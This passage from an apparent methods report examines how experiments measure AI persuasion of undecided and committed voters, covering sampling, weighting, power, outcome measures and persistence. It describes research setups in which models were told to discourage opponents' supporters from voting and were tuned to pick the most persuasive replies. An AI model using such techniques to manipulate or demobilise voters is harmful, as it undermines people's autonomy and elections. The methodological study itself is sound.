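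Asking people to rate each candidate separately resolves much of the ambiguity. The US survey already had participants rate Democrats and Republicans separately, and asked whether they were voting for one candidate or against the other. Neither question replaces candidate ratings, because someone can like a party and dislike its nominee. Two ratings of 50 could still mean mixed feelings or no feelings, so the survey also needs a question about interest in the election or likelihood of voting.

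### How a design can lose the undecided

A study can recruit undecided people without analysing them as a separate group. When Lin and colleagues analysed whether the model changed US participants' likelihood of voting, they divided all 2,306 participants, including 369 who identified as independents, into 1,259 Harris supporters and 1,047 Trump supporters. Many of the independents may have had a firm favourite, but the analysis counted even participants without one as Harris or Trump supporters. The same analysis in Canada divided all 1,530 participants into 938 supporters of Mark Carney and 592 of Pierre Poilievre, according to their rating between the two.

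That division also affected the US treatment. Researchers told the model to encourage people who initially favoured its candidate to vote and to discourage those who favoured the opponent from voting. The instructions also stated which candidate the participant leaned towards. Either statement would be false for someone at exactly 50, and the tie-breaking rule would determine whether the model urged that person to vote or stay at home. The model could also urge one person near the middle to vote and another to stay at home because their scores differed by one point.

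The main analysis of candidate preference avoided this problem by using the full 0 to 100 rating, so people near the middle contributed to the average effect. Lin and colleagues have also published their quantitative data, which would let another researcher analyse participants near 50 separately. But a new analysis can't change the model's objective in those conversations.

A better design would give undecided people their own category and instructions. The model could argue for its assigned candidate and either say nothing about turnout or encourage everyone to vote. If a study has to use two camps, its published methods should state which camp a rating of 50 falls into.

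### Why classification comes before treatment

Classifying people by their answers after the conversation can completely hide a model's effect on the undecided. Suppose 200 undecided people enter a test, and half of them talk to a model. The model turns 30 of them into firm supporters of candidate A, and nobody in the control group changes. If the researcher asks who is undecided only at the end, 70 people in the treatment group and 100 in the control group will qualify. None of those 170 people has moved, so the model appears to have no effect on the undecided, even though it persuaded 30% of the undecided people who talked to it.

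Selecting people because their opinions changed causes the opposite problem. Longpré and colleagues classified Debate.org users as starting in the middle if they marked a tie when asked whom they agreed with before the debate. They then kept only users who picked a side afterwards, which left 4,360 votes from people who began in the middle and 2,642 from people who switched sides. This suited their study of which debater had persuaded the voter. But it leaves out everyone whose opinion didn't change, so we can't conclude from the larger first number that undecided people were easier to persuade. Users also gave their "before" and "after" answers in the same vote, so some may have recalled their earlier opinion after reading the debate.

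The researcher should write down the definition of "undecided" before seeing any results. Otherwise she could try bands of 45 to 55, 40 to 60 and 30 to 70, then report whichever gives the largest effect. Software should then randomly assign people to treatment and control separately within the undecided group, so that both get almost the same number of undecided people. The control group also keeps regression to the mean from being mistaken for persuasion, since people selected for a particular answer may give a different one next time anyway.

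### Quotas, oversampling and weighting

In a screening survey, researchers ask many people a few questions and invite only some of them to the main experiment. They should place the vote question among unrelated ones and not reveal which answer qualifies. If an advertisement offers £5 to undecided voters, some people with firm views will claim to be undecided.

Quotas set the number of participants a study needs from each group. A researcher might set quotas of 500 undecided and 500 committed people, and stop inviting committed people once that quota is full. She could also set quotas for age, sex and region within each group, so that the undecided participants aren't mostly students. Quotas control only the traits they are set for, so undecided people who answer surveys quickly may still differ in other ways from those who ignore them.

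If undecided people make up 8% of voters but 50% of the sample, the study has oversampled them, and the researcher must weight the results to estimate the average effect among all voters. Each person's weight is her group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample:

weight for an undecided person = 0.08 / 0.50 = 0.16

weight for a committed person = 0.92 / 0.50 = 1.84

Weighting makes the average less precise, because the 500 committed people now determine most of it. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 1,000² / (500 × 0.16² + 500 × 1.84²), or about 586. The 1,000 participants therefore give about as precise an estimate of the average effect among all voters as 586 people chosen at random would. Oversampling is a good choice when the researcher mainly wants to know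 about undecided people, but it is inefficient if she only wants the overall average.

The accuracy of the weights depends on the population figure, so the 8% should come from a high-quality survey that defined "undecided" the same way the experiment did. If the survey counted only "don't know" answers and the experiment also included people with low certainty, the weights would be wrong.

Weighting also can't correct for a difference that nobody measured. In their replies to referees, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that people who join survey panels and choose to take part in AI studies may be easier to persuade than people who don't. Giving more weight to older or less educated panel members would not remove this difference, because they also chose to take part.

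### How many people to screen

The number of participants depends on the size of the effect, how much people's answers vary, and how often the researcher is willing to miss a real effect. A test with 80% power would detect a true effect of the chosen size in 80% of repetitions. With the usual 5% significance threshold and two groups of equal size, the formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / effect²

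SD is the residual standard deviation, the typical spread in final ratings that remains after using the first ratings to predict them. With an SD of 11 points and an effect of three points, each group needs 2 × 7.84 × 121 / 9, or about 211 people, so the study needs 422 undecided people in total. If 8% of a survey panel is undecided, the researcher has to screen 422 / 0.08, or about 5,300 people.

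Some participants will drop out. In the US experiment, 94% of the people who completed the opening questions finished the study (2,306 of 2,457), and in Canada 90% did (1,530 of 1,694). If one undecided person in ten drops out, the researcher has to start with 469 undecided people, which means screening about 5,900.

An SD of 11 is realistic for a broad sample in a US presidential election. The standard error that Lin and colleagues report for their main US result implies a residual SD of about 10.5. It is that low because the first ratings predicted the final ones very well. Without the first ratings, the SD would have been about 42 points, and detecting a three-point effect would have taken roughly 3,100 people per group.

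A first rating helps less in explaining people's final answers when researchers chose the group for having similar first ratings. If everyone starts at exactly 50, the first rating can't explain any of the differences in their final answers. The SD in the US sample is also low partly because many participants started at 0 or 100, and people with such firm views probably gave almost the same answer twice. Undecided people's answers may vary more, and the required sample size grows with the square of the SD.

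| Residual SD | People per group | Undecided people needed | People to screen if 8% are undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 points | 211 | 422 | about 5,300 |
| 15 points | 392 | 784 | 9,800 |
| 20 points | 697 | 1,394 | about 17,400 |

The 20-point row is plausible because the standard error for the middle group in the ballot-measure experiment implies a residual SD of about 20. That group covered everyone from 20 to 80, and the subject was less familiar than a presidential election, so the figure may not apply to undecided voters choosing between two famous candidates. But a researcher who planned for an SD of 11 and found one of 20 would have 80% power only for effects of at least about 5.5 points. A pilot study with a few dozen undecided people in each group would give a rough SD before the researcher sets a budget.

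These figures are all for measuring the effect on undecided people alone. Showing that they move more than committed people takes a considerably larger sample, because the difference between two estimated effects is less certain than either effect alone. If the study doesn't have to be about an election, the researcher can reduce screening by choosing issues on which more people are undecided. If 30% of the panel has no settled view on an issue, she needs to screen about 1,400 people instead of 5,300. She could also ask each person about ten issues and have the model discuss one they are undecided on, so that few people would be screened out. Either way, the result would apply to people undecided about a policy, who may respond differently from people who can't choose between two presidential candidates.

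## Measuring a change of belief

A conversation with a model might make someone surer of her view, change her vote or lead her to give money to a cause. No single question measures all of these. The choice of outcome also affects which audience seems to have changed, because some measures mainly detect changes in undecided people and others in committed ones.

### Ratings, scales and votes

A rating of how persuasive a text seems is the measure furthest from actual behavior. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) warn in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* that such ratings may overstate persuasion, since people may give the answer that looks good or treat the message as hypothetical. A committed supporter can call an argument for her own side excellent without changing her view, and an opponent can admire its style but still reject it. An undecided person may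 find it convincing because it is the first argument she has read, and might say the same of the opposing one.

Asking people how much they changed their minds is a risky alternative. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) note that such questions suffer from response substitution, where people answer a different question from the one asked. For instance, someone who liked the message may say it changed her mind to praise it.

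Asking people how much they agree on the same scale before and after the message comes closer to measuring persuasion. This works best for people who start away from the ends of the scale, because someone already at the top can't go higher. The response options also matter. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) used a scale with six positions (0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100) and no neutral option. Undecided participants had to pick a side, so the data can't distinguish them from mild supporters or opponents.

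A battery of several questions reduces the noise from a careless click. If any two items correlate at r, the reliability of the average of k items (the share of its variation that reflects the underlying attitude) is:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.5, one item has a reliability of 0.5, three items 0.75 and four items 0.8. The formula assumes that all the items measure the same attitude. A battery can also distinguish people whom a single rating would group together. For example, someone who strongly agrees that nuclear power cuts emissions but strongly rejects a power station near her town may have the same average, 50, as someone who answers 50 to every item. Committed people who already give the highest rating on an easy item may still have room to move on a harder one.

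None of these measures shows how sure people are. In this invented example, three undecided people and one committed supporter talk to a model.

| Participant | Rating before | Rating after | Certainty before | Certainty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided, moves towards the model's position | 50 | 70 | 20 | 60 |
| Undecided, moves away from it | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| Undecided, settles on a middle view | 50 | 50 | 20 | 60 |
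| Committed supporter | 100 | 100 | 95 | 70 |

The average rating of the undecided people stays at 50, although all three have made up their minds. The supporter gives the same rating twice but has become less sure, which could matter if someone challenges her view later. Thinking about nuclear power for ten minutes may make people surer whatever the model argues. A researcher who asks about certainty could rule this out by adding a third group that discusses nuclear power with a neutral model, since a control group that chats about gardening doesn't think about the topic.

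Certainty is only one part of an attitude's strength. Liu and colleagues measured another part by having participants drag a circle labelled "me" towards a circle representing the topic. The average overlap was 25 out of 100, so the topics were not central to most people's sense of themselves. Evidence from such topics may not apply to beliefs that are central to people's lives.

A survey that asks about vote choice but not likelihood of voting can show when an undecided person picks a side, but it misses most changes in committed people. In the US election experiment by Lin and colleagues, Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump model put their likelihood of voting 2.2 points higher than those who talked to the pro-Harris model. Among Harris supporters, likelihood of voting was 2.1 points higher for those who talked to the pro-Harris model. At least half of each group had already answered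 100%. Among the rest, the difference was 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 points for Harris supporters.

These gains may explain a puzzle in the vote-choice results. Each model raised the share of people choosing its candidate, and the increase did not differ significantly between that candidate's supporters and opponents. Lin and colleagues suggest that the models persuaded opponents and mobilised supporters. A scale of candidate preference would have detected mainly the persuasion. Both outcomes are still stated intentions, and it takes no effort to say that you will vote.

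### Signing and giving

Behaviour is a stronger outcome when it requires effort or commitment from the participant. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, in which a model tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects including facial recognition, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. People who agreed to sign could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and accept updates from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. The signing rate was 12.8 percentage points higher in the first experiment, and 19.7 points higher in the second, than among people who had discussed a neutral subject with a model.

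The methods that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for raising support for the petition. But it increased signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine all the others. Across the 15 versions of the treatment in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05.

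That correlation of 0.05 is imprecise, because with 15 data points the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.55. In the second experiment, the eight strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which makes any relationship hard to detect. The results are a good reason not to assume that a ranking of models by attitude change also holds for behaviour, though they don't prove that attitude change and action are unrelated.

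In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among those who had. In the first experiment, supporters were those who had scored above 5 on a 7-point scale, so the "non-supporters" included opponents, undecided people and some mild supporters. An evaluator who measured only attitudes would conclude that the model had hardly affected committed supporters, although they were the people it was most successful in persuading to sign.

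Another test of behaviour uses money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. As people arrived, software assigned them to a model, a human persuader or a control conversation on a non-political subject. It did not reveal whether the persuader was a model or a human. The first three experiments measured attitudes to ten UK policies by averaging three items, each scored from 0 to 100.

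| Human persuaders | Effect compared with control (scale points) | AI's lead over them (scale points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did paid research beforehand and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed. This also cut the checkable factual claims it made from about 37 to about 12 per conversation.

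In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation (median length ten minutes), each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, people who talked to the model gave 21.3 pence more, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The difference was 14.7 pence (confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1).

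Hackenburg and colleagues report these amounts as percentage points of the bonus, which a reader could mistake for a share of people. The share who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the model than with the canvassers. Among those who gave, the average gift was 12.9 pence larger with the model. This second comparison is less reliable because the model and the canvassers may have persuaded different kinds of people to give, and random assignment doesn't make the two groups of donors alike.

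The donation result makes it harder to dismiss AI persuasion as people choosing higher numbers to be polite, since participants gave up money they could have kept. But they could lose at most £1, which the researchers had just given them. The canvassers also had to type, and they might do better face to face. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the results may differ for large or recurring donations and for votes.

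The study breaks down its attitude results by participants' initial agreement. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for people at the 75th, though those who already agreed had less room to move. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. These figures compare opposed with aligned participants and don't isolate undecided ones. The main donation analysis adjusts for each person's earlier support for the charity and willingness to give. This makes the average more precise but doesn't show whether the money came from existing sympathisers or from people with no view of the charity.

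### Asking once or twice

Researchers can ask for an opinion only after the message, or both before and after it. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked only afterwards. Their 25,982 US participants read a message by one of 24 models, a message by a human, or no message, and then answered four questions on one policy. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the study did not record who was undecided or committed on the policy before reading.

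Asking beforehand provides that record and usually makes the estimate more precise. If first and final ratings correlate at r, adjusting for the first rating multiplies the number of people needed by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.9 cuts the sample to 19% of its original size, and a correlation of 0.5 cuts it to 75%. Subtracting the first rating from the final one is riskier because it can increase the number of people needed. When both ratings have the same spread, subtraction multiplies that number by 2 × (1 − r), so a correlation of 0.4 would require 20% more people than ignoring the first rating.

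Researchers have often avoided asking the same question twice because they fear that the first answer will affect the second. Someone who has just clicked 80 may want to seem consistent and click 80 again, which would hide real persuasion. Or the repeated question may reveal what the study is about and lead them to give the answer they think the researchers want (a demand effect). The two biases work in opposite directions and could partly cancel out.

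Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) compared the designs in six studies. Asking twice tended to give the same treatment effects as asking once, with substantially better precision. Mummolo and Peterson (2019) tested for demand effects by repeating five survey experiments with more than 12,000 participants and telling some of them what the researchers expected to find. Telling them didn't change the treatment effects, and even paying people to answer as the researchers expected didn't consistently produce demand effects.

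These results favour asking before and after, but neither project studied long conversations with a language model. A participant who has spent ten minutes with a courteous partner may feel more pressure to concede a few points than one who has read a paragraph in a survey. Undecided people might be more prone to this because they have no firm view to defend, though that is conjecture. An evaluator can check whether the first rating distorts the result by randomly omitting it for some people in both the treatment and control groups. If the treatment effect is eight points with the first rating and three without it, the first rating is probably distorting the result. This check needs a large sample because it compares two uncertain treatment effects.

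A before-and-after design still needs a control group. In Lin and colleagues' Canadian experiment, supporters of Mark Carney who started below 100% likelihood of voting rose by 5.4 points after talking to the pro-Carney model, and those who started at 100% fell by 1.2 points. Regression to the mean could produce this pattern even if the model neither energised hesitant supporters nor discouraged keen ones. The comparison between the two models showed no significant effect on Carney supporters' likelihood of voting.

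### Measuring during the conversation

Two ratings don't show when a person's belief changed or whether it changed back. Researchers can track this by scoring what participants write or by asking for a new rating after each message.

Liu and colleagues scored the messages participants wrote while debating a chatbot. In April 2026, 403 US adults each had a three-round debate with GPT-4o, which argued against their initial position on either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. The researchers told some participants that the chatbot was American and others that it was Chinese, and the label made no detectable difference to attitude change. They then used GPT-5.5 to rate how far each of the 1,209 participant messages agreed with the statement under debate. The model rated each message separately, without the chatbot's replies or the round number.

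The participants' written positions moved towards the chatbot's by an average of 9.3 points per round, with an estimated shift of about 11.5 points per round on social media and 7.0 on surveillance. But the participants' own ratings before and after the debate showed no such difference between the topics. The change in a person's own rating correlated only modestly with the change in their written position, and not significantly with the scores from a second method based on sentence similarity.

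Scored messages are better evidence of how a debate unfolded than of what people believed, because someone can write "fair point" to be polite, or argue to the end and then privately change her mind. The wording of a debate topic can also skew automatic scores. Software first rated the social media debates as far more toxic than those on other topics, with toxicity falling over time. Replacing topic words such as "stupid" with neutral phrases removed about 90% of the difference between topics and all of the decline.

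Every participant in this experiment faced a chatbot arguing against them, so there was no control group to show how far ratings would have moved without the chatbot's arguments. The average rating moved about ten points towards the chatbot's position, but some of that could be regression to the mean.

Moore and colleagues had participants rate the same statement from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each message from GPT-5, and again at the end. A typical four-message conversation therefore produced six ratings. A control group answered the same questions about one statement while discussing an unrelated one, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

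Moore and colleagues sorted the sequences of ratings with a clustering algorithm and found two patterns. In one, 44 people moved by an average of about 4 points. In the other, 40 people moved by about 44 points, with a large early shift followed by a partial return. A developer who saw only the average across all 84 people, about 23 points, might think the model had a moderate effect on everyone.

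This is weaker evidence that there are two kinds of people than it first appears. A clustering algorithm can split a smooth range of responses into groups, and Moore and colleagues say that the total amount of movement largely drove the division. They also warn that asking people repeatedly may change their behaviour or encourage them to keep their answers stable. Committed people might become more reluctant to change their answer after stating the same number three times, and undecided people might start to form a view because they are repeatedly asked for one. A researcher could test this by asking a random half of the participants only at the beginning and end.

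"Probabilistic" in the paper's title refers to a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs with a probability attached to each. For example, a person who believes that short videos reduce attention spans is more likely to agree that social media makes people stupid. In one part of the project, 76 participants rated supporting beliefs like this one, as well as the main statement, before and after the conversation. Rating the supporting beliefs could be useful for measuring change in undecided people, who may accept a new supporting belief before they are ready to change their overall view.

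### How long the change lasts

To measure persistence, researchers contact participants again and divide the later treatment effect by the immediate one:

persistence = effect at follow-up / immediate effect

The immediate and later effects used to calculate persistence should come from the same people. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone from the expert-persuader experiments to a follow-up survey, and 2,782 people rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so about 14% of it persisted. The later effect's confidence interval was 0.4 to 3.3 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

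Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the conversation. The AI and the canvassers no longer had a detectable effect on how much participants gave, but the money from the first round had already gone to the charity. Whether an effect lasts matters most when people decide weeks after the conversation, and much less when they can sign, pay or vote straight away.

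Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as inattention or a wish to please the researchers. Their argument is persuasive for the 1.9 points that lasted. The 11 points that disappeared could have been real changes of mind that faded, or partly a demand effect that ended with the session.

The figures for the two large political studies are higher. About a third of the effect remained after roughly a month in the US election experiment, and 36% to 42% remained after one month in the British study of 19 models. Both follow-ups were much shorter, so the higher figures don't show that one kind of persuasion lasts longer than another.

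Drop-out can distort these shares. Suppose a model moves everyone by ten points, and a month later half of them have kept the whole change and half have lost it all. The true persistence is 50%. If 90% of the people who kept their new view return for the follow-up but only 60% of the others do, the average remaining effect among those who return is (0.9 × 10) / (0.9 + 0.6) = 6 points, and persistence appears to be 60%. Limiting both measurements to the people who return doesn't correct this, because everyone's immediate effect was ten points.

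A cautious researcher can assume that people who miss the follow-up have gone back to their original view. Lin and colleagues did this for the 16% of US participants who missed theirs, and their persistence results remained statistically significant. If the participants who returned kept a third of the initial effect, and the others had moved just as far at first, this assumption would reduce the remaining effect to 0.84 × 33%, or about 28%, of the initial effect.

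Another method, Lee bounds, deals with unequal drop-out between groups. If 960 of 1,000 people finish in the AI group and 940 of 1,000 in the human group, the researcher discards the 20 highest final ratings from the AI group to get the lowest plausible difference between the groups. To get the highest plausible difference, the researcher discards the 20 lowest ratings instead. The method assumes that being in the AI group made nobody more likely to leave. In the expert-persuader study, between 3.5% and 5% of participants dropped out after being matched with a partner, and drop-out was uneven across groups in the first two experiments. The AI's advantage remained above zero even at the lower bound.

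Researchers can also estimate persistence by checking whether the people who moved most during the conversation were still furthest from their first rating later. Errors in the first rating can create false evidence of persistence. Suppose a woman whose real view is 60 clicks 50 by mistake, then answers 60 immediately after the conversation and again a month later. She seems to have made a lasting ten-point move, though her view never changed. Lin and colleagues therefore adjusted for the first rating when they related immediate changes to later ones.

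Measuring whether persuasion lasts takes many more participants when undecided people are analyzed separately. If an immediate effect of six points shrinks to two, detecting the smaller effect requires about nine times as many people, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

### Why results are hard to pool

The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, published in December 2025, combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants to compare models with human persuaders. It found almost no difference in persuasiveness on average. Both could still be persuasive, since the comparison measures only the difference between them. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is too old to contradict the more recent contest with debaters and canvassers.

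The 12 estimates don't measure the same thing. Eight concern attitudes or support for a policy, two are ratings of how effective a vaccination message seemed, one is an intention to act, and one is the share of people who complied with a persuader during a quiz. When a study had more than one outcome, Hölbling and colleagues picked the one closest to a real change in belief or behaviour. They couldn't do so for the vaccination studies, which had only ratings of the message.

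To combine the results, Hölbling and colleagues converted each one to Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, with a small correction for sample size. The average g was 0.02. About 76% of the variation between the estimates was beyond what chance would produce. Differences in the model, the subject and the form of the conversation together accounted for most of it, but an analysis with several explanatory factors and only 12 estimates can easily fit noise.

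Converting results to a common unit doesn't make the outcomes equivalent, and it can distort comparisons between audiences. Suppose a model moves both a general sample and an undecided sample by five scale points. If the standard deviation of answers is 30 points in the general sample, g is 5 / 30, or about 0.17. If it is only 10 points in the undecided sample, because the researcher selected people near the middle, g is 5 / 10 = 0.5. The undecided group would appear three times as persuadable although both groups moved by the same amount. An evaluator who compares audiences should therefore publish the effect in the original units, along with the standard deviation in each group.

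## What experiments have found about who changes their mind

In most experiments on AI persuasion, people who start out opposed to the model's position move furthest on an attitude scale. It is much less clear how undecided people compare, because the main experiments either sorted everyone into two camps or singled out the people who disagreed.

### Three election experiments

Lin and colleagues used nearly the same design before elections in the United States (2,306 participants), Canada (1,530) and Poland (2,118). Participants rated their preference between two leading candidates from 0 to 100, chose the policy issue that mattered most to them and explained why. About half of the Americans chose a personal quality, such as integrity, instead of a policy. A model then argued for one of the two candidates, picked at random, over three rounds of messages.

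None of these experiments had a control group, so the results compare people who talked to a model arguing for one candidate with people who talked to a model arguing for the other. After adjusting for participants' first ratings, the two groups' ratings differed by 2.9 scale points in the United States (confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7), 10.0 in Canada (7.5 to 12.6) and 9.9 in Poland (6.7 to 13.2). The Canadian and Polish figures come from models with the standard instructions, which allowed them to use facts.

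In Canada and Poland, people moved towards the candidate their model supported by about half the gap on average. Canadians moved 4.6 points towards Mark Carney when the model supported him and 5.2 points towards Pierre Poilievre when it supported him. Poles moved 5.2 points towards whichever candidate the model supported.

Opponents moved further than these averages. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), a Cornell University account of the research, reports that American conversations about policy moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. It also reports that opposing voters in Canada and Poland moved by about ten points. If that figure is right, existing supporters can hardly have moved at all. Carney supporters made up 61% of the Canadian sample, so a ten-point shift among them would move the average 6.1 points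 towards Poilievre, more than the 5.2 points for the whole sample.

Lin and colleagues' regression provides some evidence that Trump supporters in the US were easier to persuade than Harris supporters. The choice of model made a difference of about 3.7 points for someone who started at about 85 on the scale, near the Trump end, and about 2.1 points for someone who started near the Harris end. But the confidence interval for the gap between these effects only just excludes zero, and in Canada and Poland the researchers found no reliable sign that one candidate's supporters responded more than the other's. The gap may also have arisen because the pro-Harris model had better arguments, rather than because Trump supporters were easier to persuade.

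In Poland, Lin and colleagues sorted everyone into two camps, which made "supporter" a very broad label. They counted 926 people, or 44% of the sample, as supporters of Karol Nawrocki. After the conversation, only 13% to 20% of participants said they would vote for him in the first round, depending on which model they had talked to. More than half of his "supporters" therefore preferred him to Rafał Trzaskowski but planned to vote for somebody else or not to vote.

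The same calculation for all three countries shows how many people in each sample were outside both camps when it came to voting.

| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two models' audiences on the preference scale | 2.9 points | 10.0 points | 9.9 points |
| Participants who named neither candidate after the conversation | about 10% | about 20% | about half (first round) |

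Effects were smallest in the country where nearly everyone had picked one of the two candidates. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one of Nature's referees asked whether AI persuasion might work differently in two-party and multi-party systems. The table is consistent with that idea, but it is weak evidence because the three elections differ in many ways. The Polish effect was also no larger than the Canadian one, although far more Poles named neither candidate.

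In one of the published conversations, a Polish participant apparently preferred Grzegorz Braun, a candidate outside the main contest. The model granted that Braun might hold similar views on immigration, but argued that only Nawrocki had the political backing to act on them. The participant had reported an 89% chance of voting, and so was hardly undecided in the usual sense. But people like this are still part of the swing audience, because their votes could move between candidates with similar positions.

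### Why the preference scale and the vote question disagree

Opponents moved further than supporters on the American preference scale, but the two camps seemed to respond similarly on the vote question. Lin and colleagues found that the pro-Harris model raised the share of participants who would vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, with an estimated difference of 0.2 points between Trump and Harris supporters. The pro-Trump model raised Trump's share by 1.4 points, with an estimated difference of 0.7 points between the camps. Neither difference was statistically significant.

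Both results can be true if, as Lin and colleagues suggest, the models persuaded opponents and mobilised supporters. Suppose 100 Trump supporters and 100 Harris supporters talk to a pro-Harris model, with these invented results.

| | Trump supporters | Harris supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Average movement towards Harris | 4 scale points | 1 scale point |
| People who switch from Trump to Harris | 2 | 0 |
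| People who switch from not voting to Harris | 0 | 2 |
| Harris's gain | 2 votes | 2 votes |

Most of the Trump supporters move without changing their votes, while the two Harris supporters who decide to vote barely change their ratings.

This can only happen if some supporters weren't already planning to vote for their candidate. The published averages imply that, before the conversation, roughly one Harris supporter in ten and one Trump supporter in eight did not say they planned to vote for the candidate they preferred. This estimate assumes that almost nobody planned to vote for the candidate they liked less. These hesitant supporters may have included some of the most undecided people in the study, but they were counted as supporters because of their answers on the preference scale.

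The study may also have been too imprecise to detect a difference between the camps. The confidence interval for the difference in the pro-Harris model's effect runs from about −2.0 to 1.7 percentage points, which is wide compared with the average effect of 2.1. One camp could have moved by about three points and the other by about one without the study detecting it. The results are therefore compatible with equal effects but don't demonstrate them.

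The Canadian vote results differ in size depending on whether they cover all participants or only those who did not already support the candidate. Across the whole sample, Carney's share rose by 5.0 points after conversations with the pro-Carney model, and Poilievre's rose by 7.2 points after conversations with the pro-Poilievre model. In replies to referees, Lin and colleagues describe changes of roughly ten percentage points among "initial non-supporters". About 48% of participants already intended to vote for Carney and so could not add to his gain. Dividing that gain by the remaining 52% gives 5.0 / 0.52 = 9.6%. About 29% already intended to vote for Poilievre, so the same calculation gives 7.2 / 0.71 = 10.1%.

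The ten-point figure is therefore close to a persuasion rate. It doesn't show that committed opponents were twice as persuadable as the average participant, because the people who could still be won over included supporters of smaller parties and people who hadn't planned to vote. The same calculation for the United States gives about 4% for the pro-Harris model and 2% for the pro-Trump model. All four rates compare answers before and after the conversation with no control group, so they could partly reflect people who would have changed their answers anyway.

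### Policy issues

People usually know less about a particular policy than about a presidential candidate, and models have larger effects on policy opinions. The 19-model study by Hackenburg and colleagues found effects of 8.6 to 11.8 scale points for several leading models of early 2025. Unlike the election experiments, it had a control group, and it covered 707 issues, so its results depend less on any one issue.

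The largest effects came from a configuration that combined the most persuasive methods. Vargiu and Nai report an estimated shift of 16 points on average and 26 points among participants who initially disagreed with the position. In Waldron's account, David Rand, a senior author of both this study and the election study, gave the second figure as 25 points.

The two averages don't show whether opponents are the most persuadable audience, because neither isolates undecided people. If half of the participants disagreed at first and moved by 26 points on average, the other half must have moved by six to give the overall average of 16. That other half includes both people who already agreed and people with no settled view. Their average would be six if both groups moved by six points, but also if undecided people made up a fifth of that half and moved by 26 points while those who already agreed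 moved by one.

The training method may also favour arguments that work on opponents. In the study's most effective persuasion training, Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 conversations to build a second model that predicted how much each reply would change a person's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. If opponents tend to move further on the scale, a system trained this way will learn mostly from arguments that work on them. It is unknown whether this happened, but a developer could check by training another version on conversations with undecided people and testing both versions on both audiences.

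Giving the models information about a participant's views made them only slightly more persuasive. In some conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model the participant's initial rating and written reasons, or used a model trained on data about participants' attitudes, age, gender and party. These methods added an average of 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. Similarly, in Poland, Lin and colleagues found no detectable effect on persuasion when they told the model to make arguments for voters in general instead of tailoring them to the participant, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate loss.

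In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two studies on controversial political issues in the United States. They tested messages customised to the reader and messages that encouraged people to think the issue through by interacting with the model. Neither type was clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

The three projects broadly agree on customisation but not on interaction, since Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because a study that found interaction "not clearly more persuasive" could have missed a real advantage. These findings don't show that undecided and committed people respond to the same arguments, and the Debate.org research by Longpré and colleagues gives some reason to think they don't.

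*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* tests written messages on a range of proposed policies, with particular attention to polarised ones. On some polarised policies, as in elections, a person may have a firm habit of siding with her party, even if she has no opinion about the details. An evaluator looking for undecided people on a polarised issue should therefore ask about both the policy and party loyalty, because either answer alone could mislead.

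### Why opponents might move further

Regression to the mean could explain part of the difference between supporters and opponents in the election experiments. A Trump supporter whose rating drifts from 98 to 95 appears to have moved towards the pro-Harris model's position, or away from the pro-Trump model's. This drift makes people who oppose the model's candidate look more persuadable, and people who support that candidate look less so.

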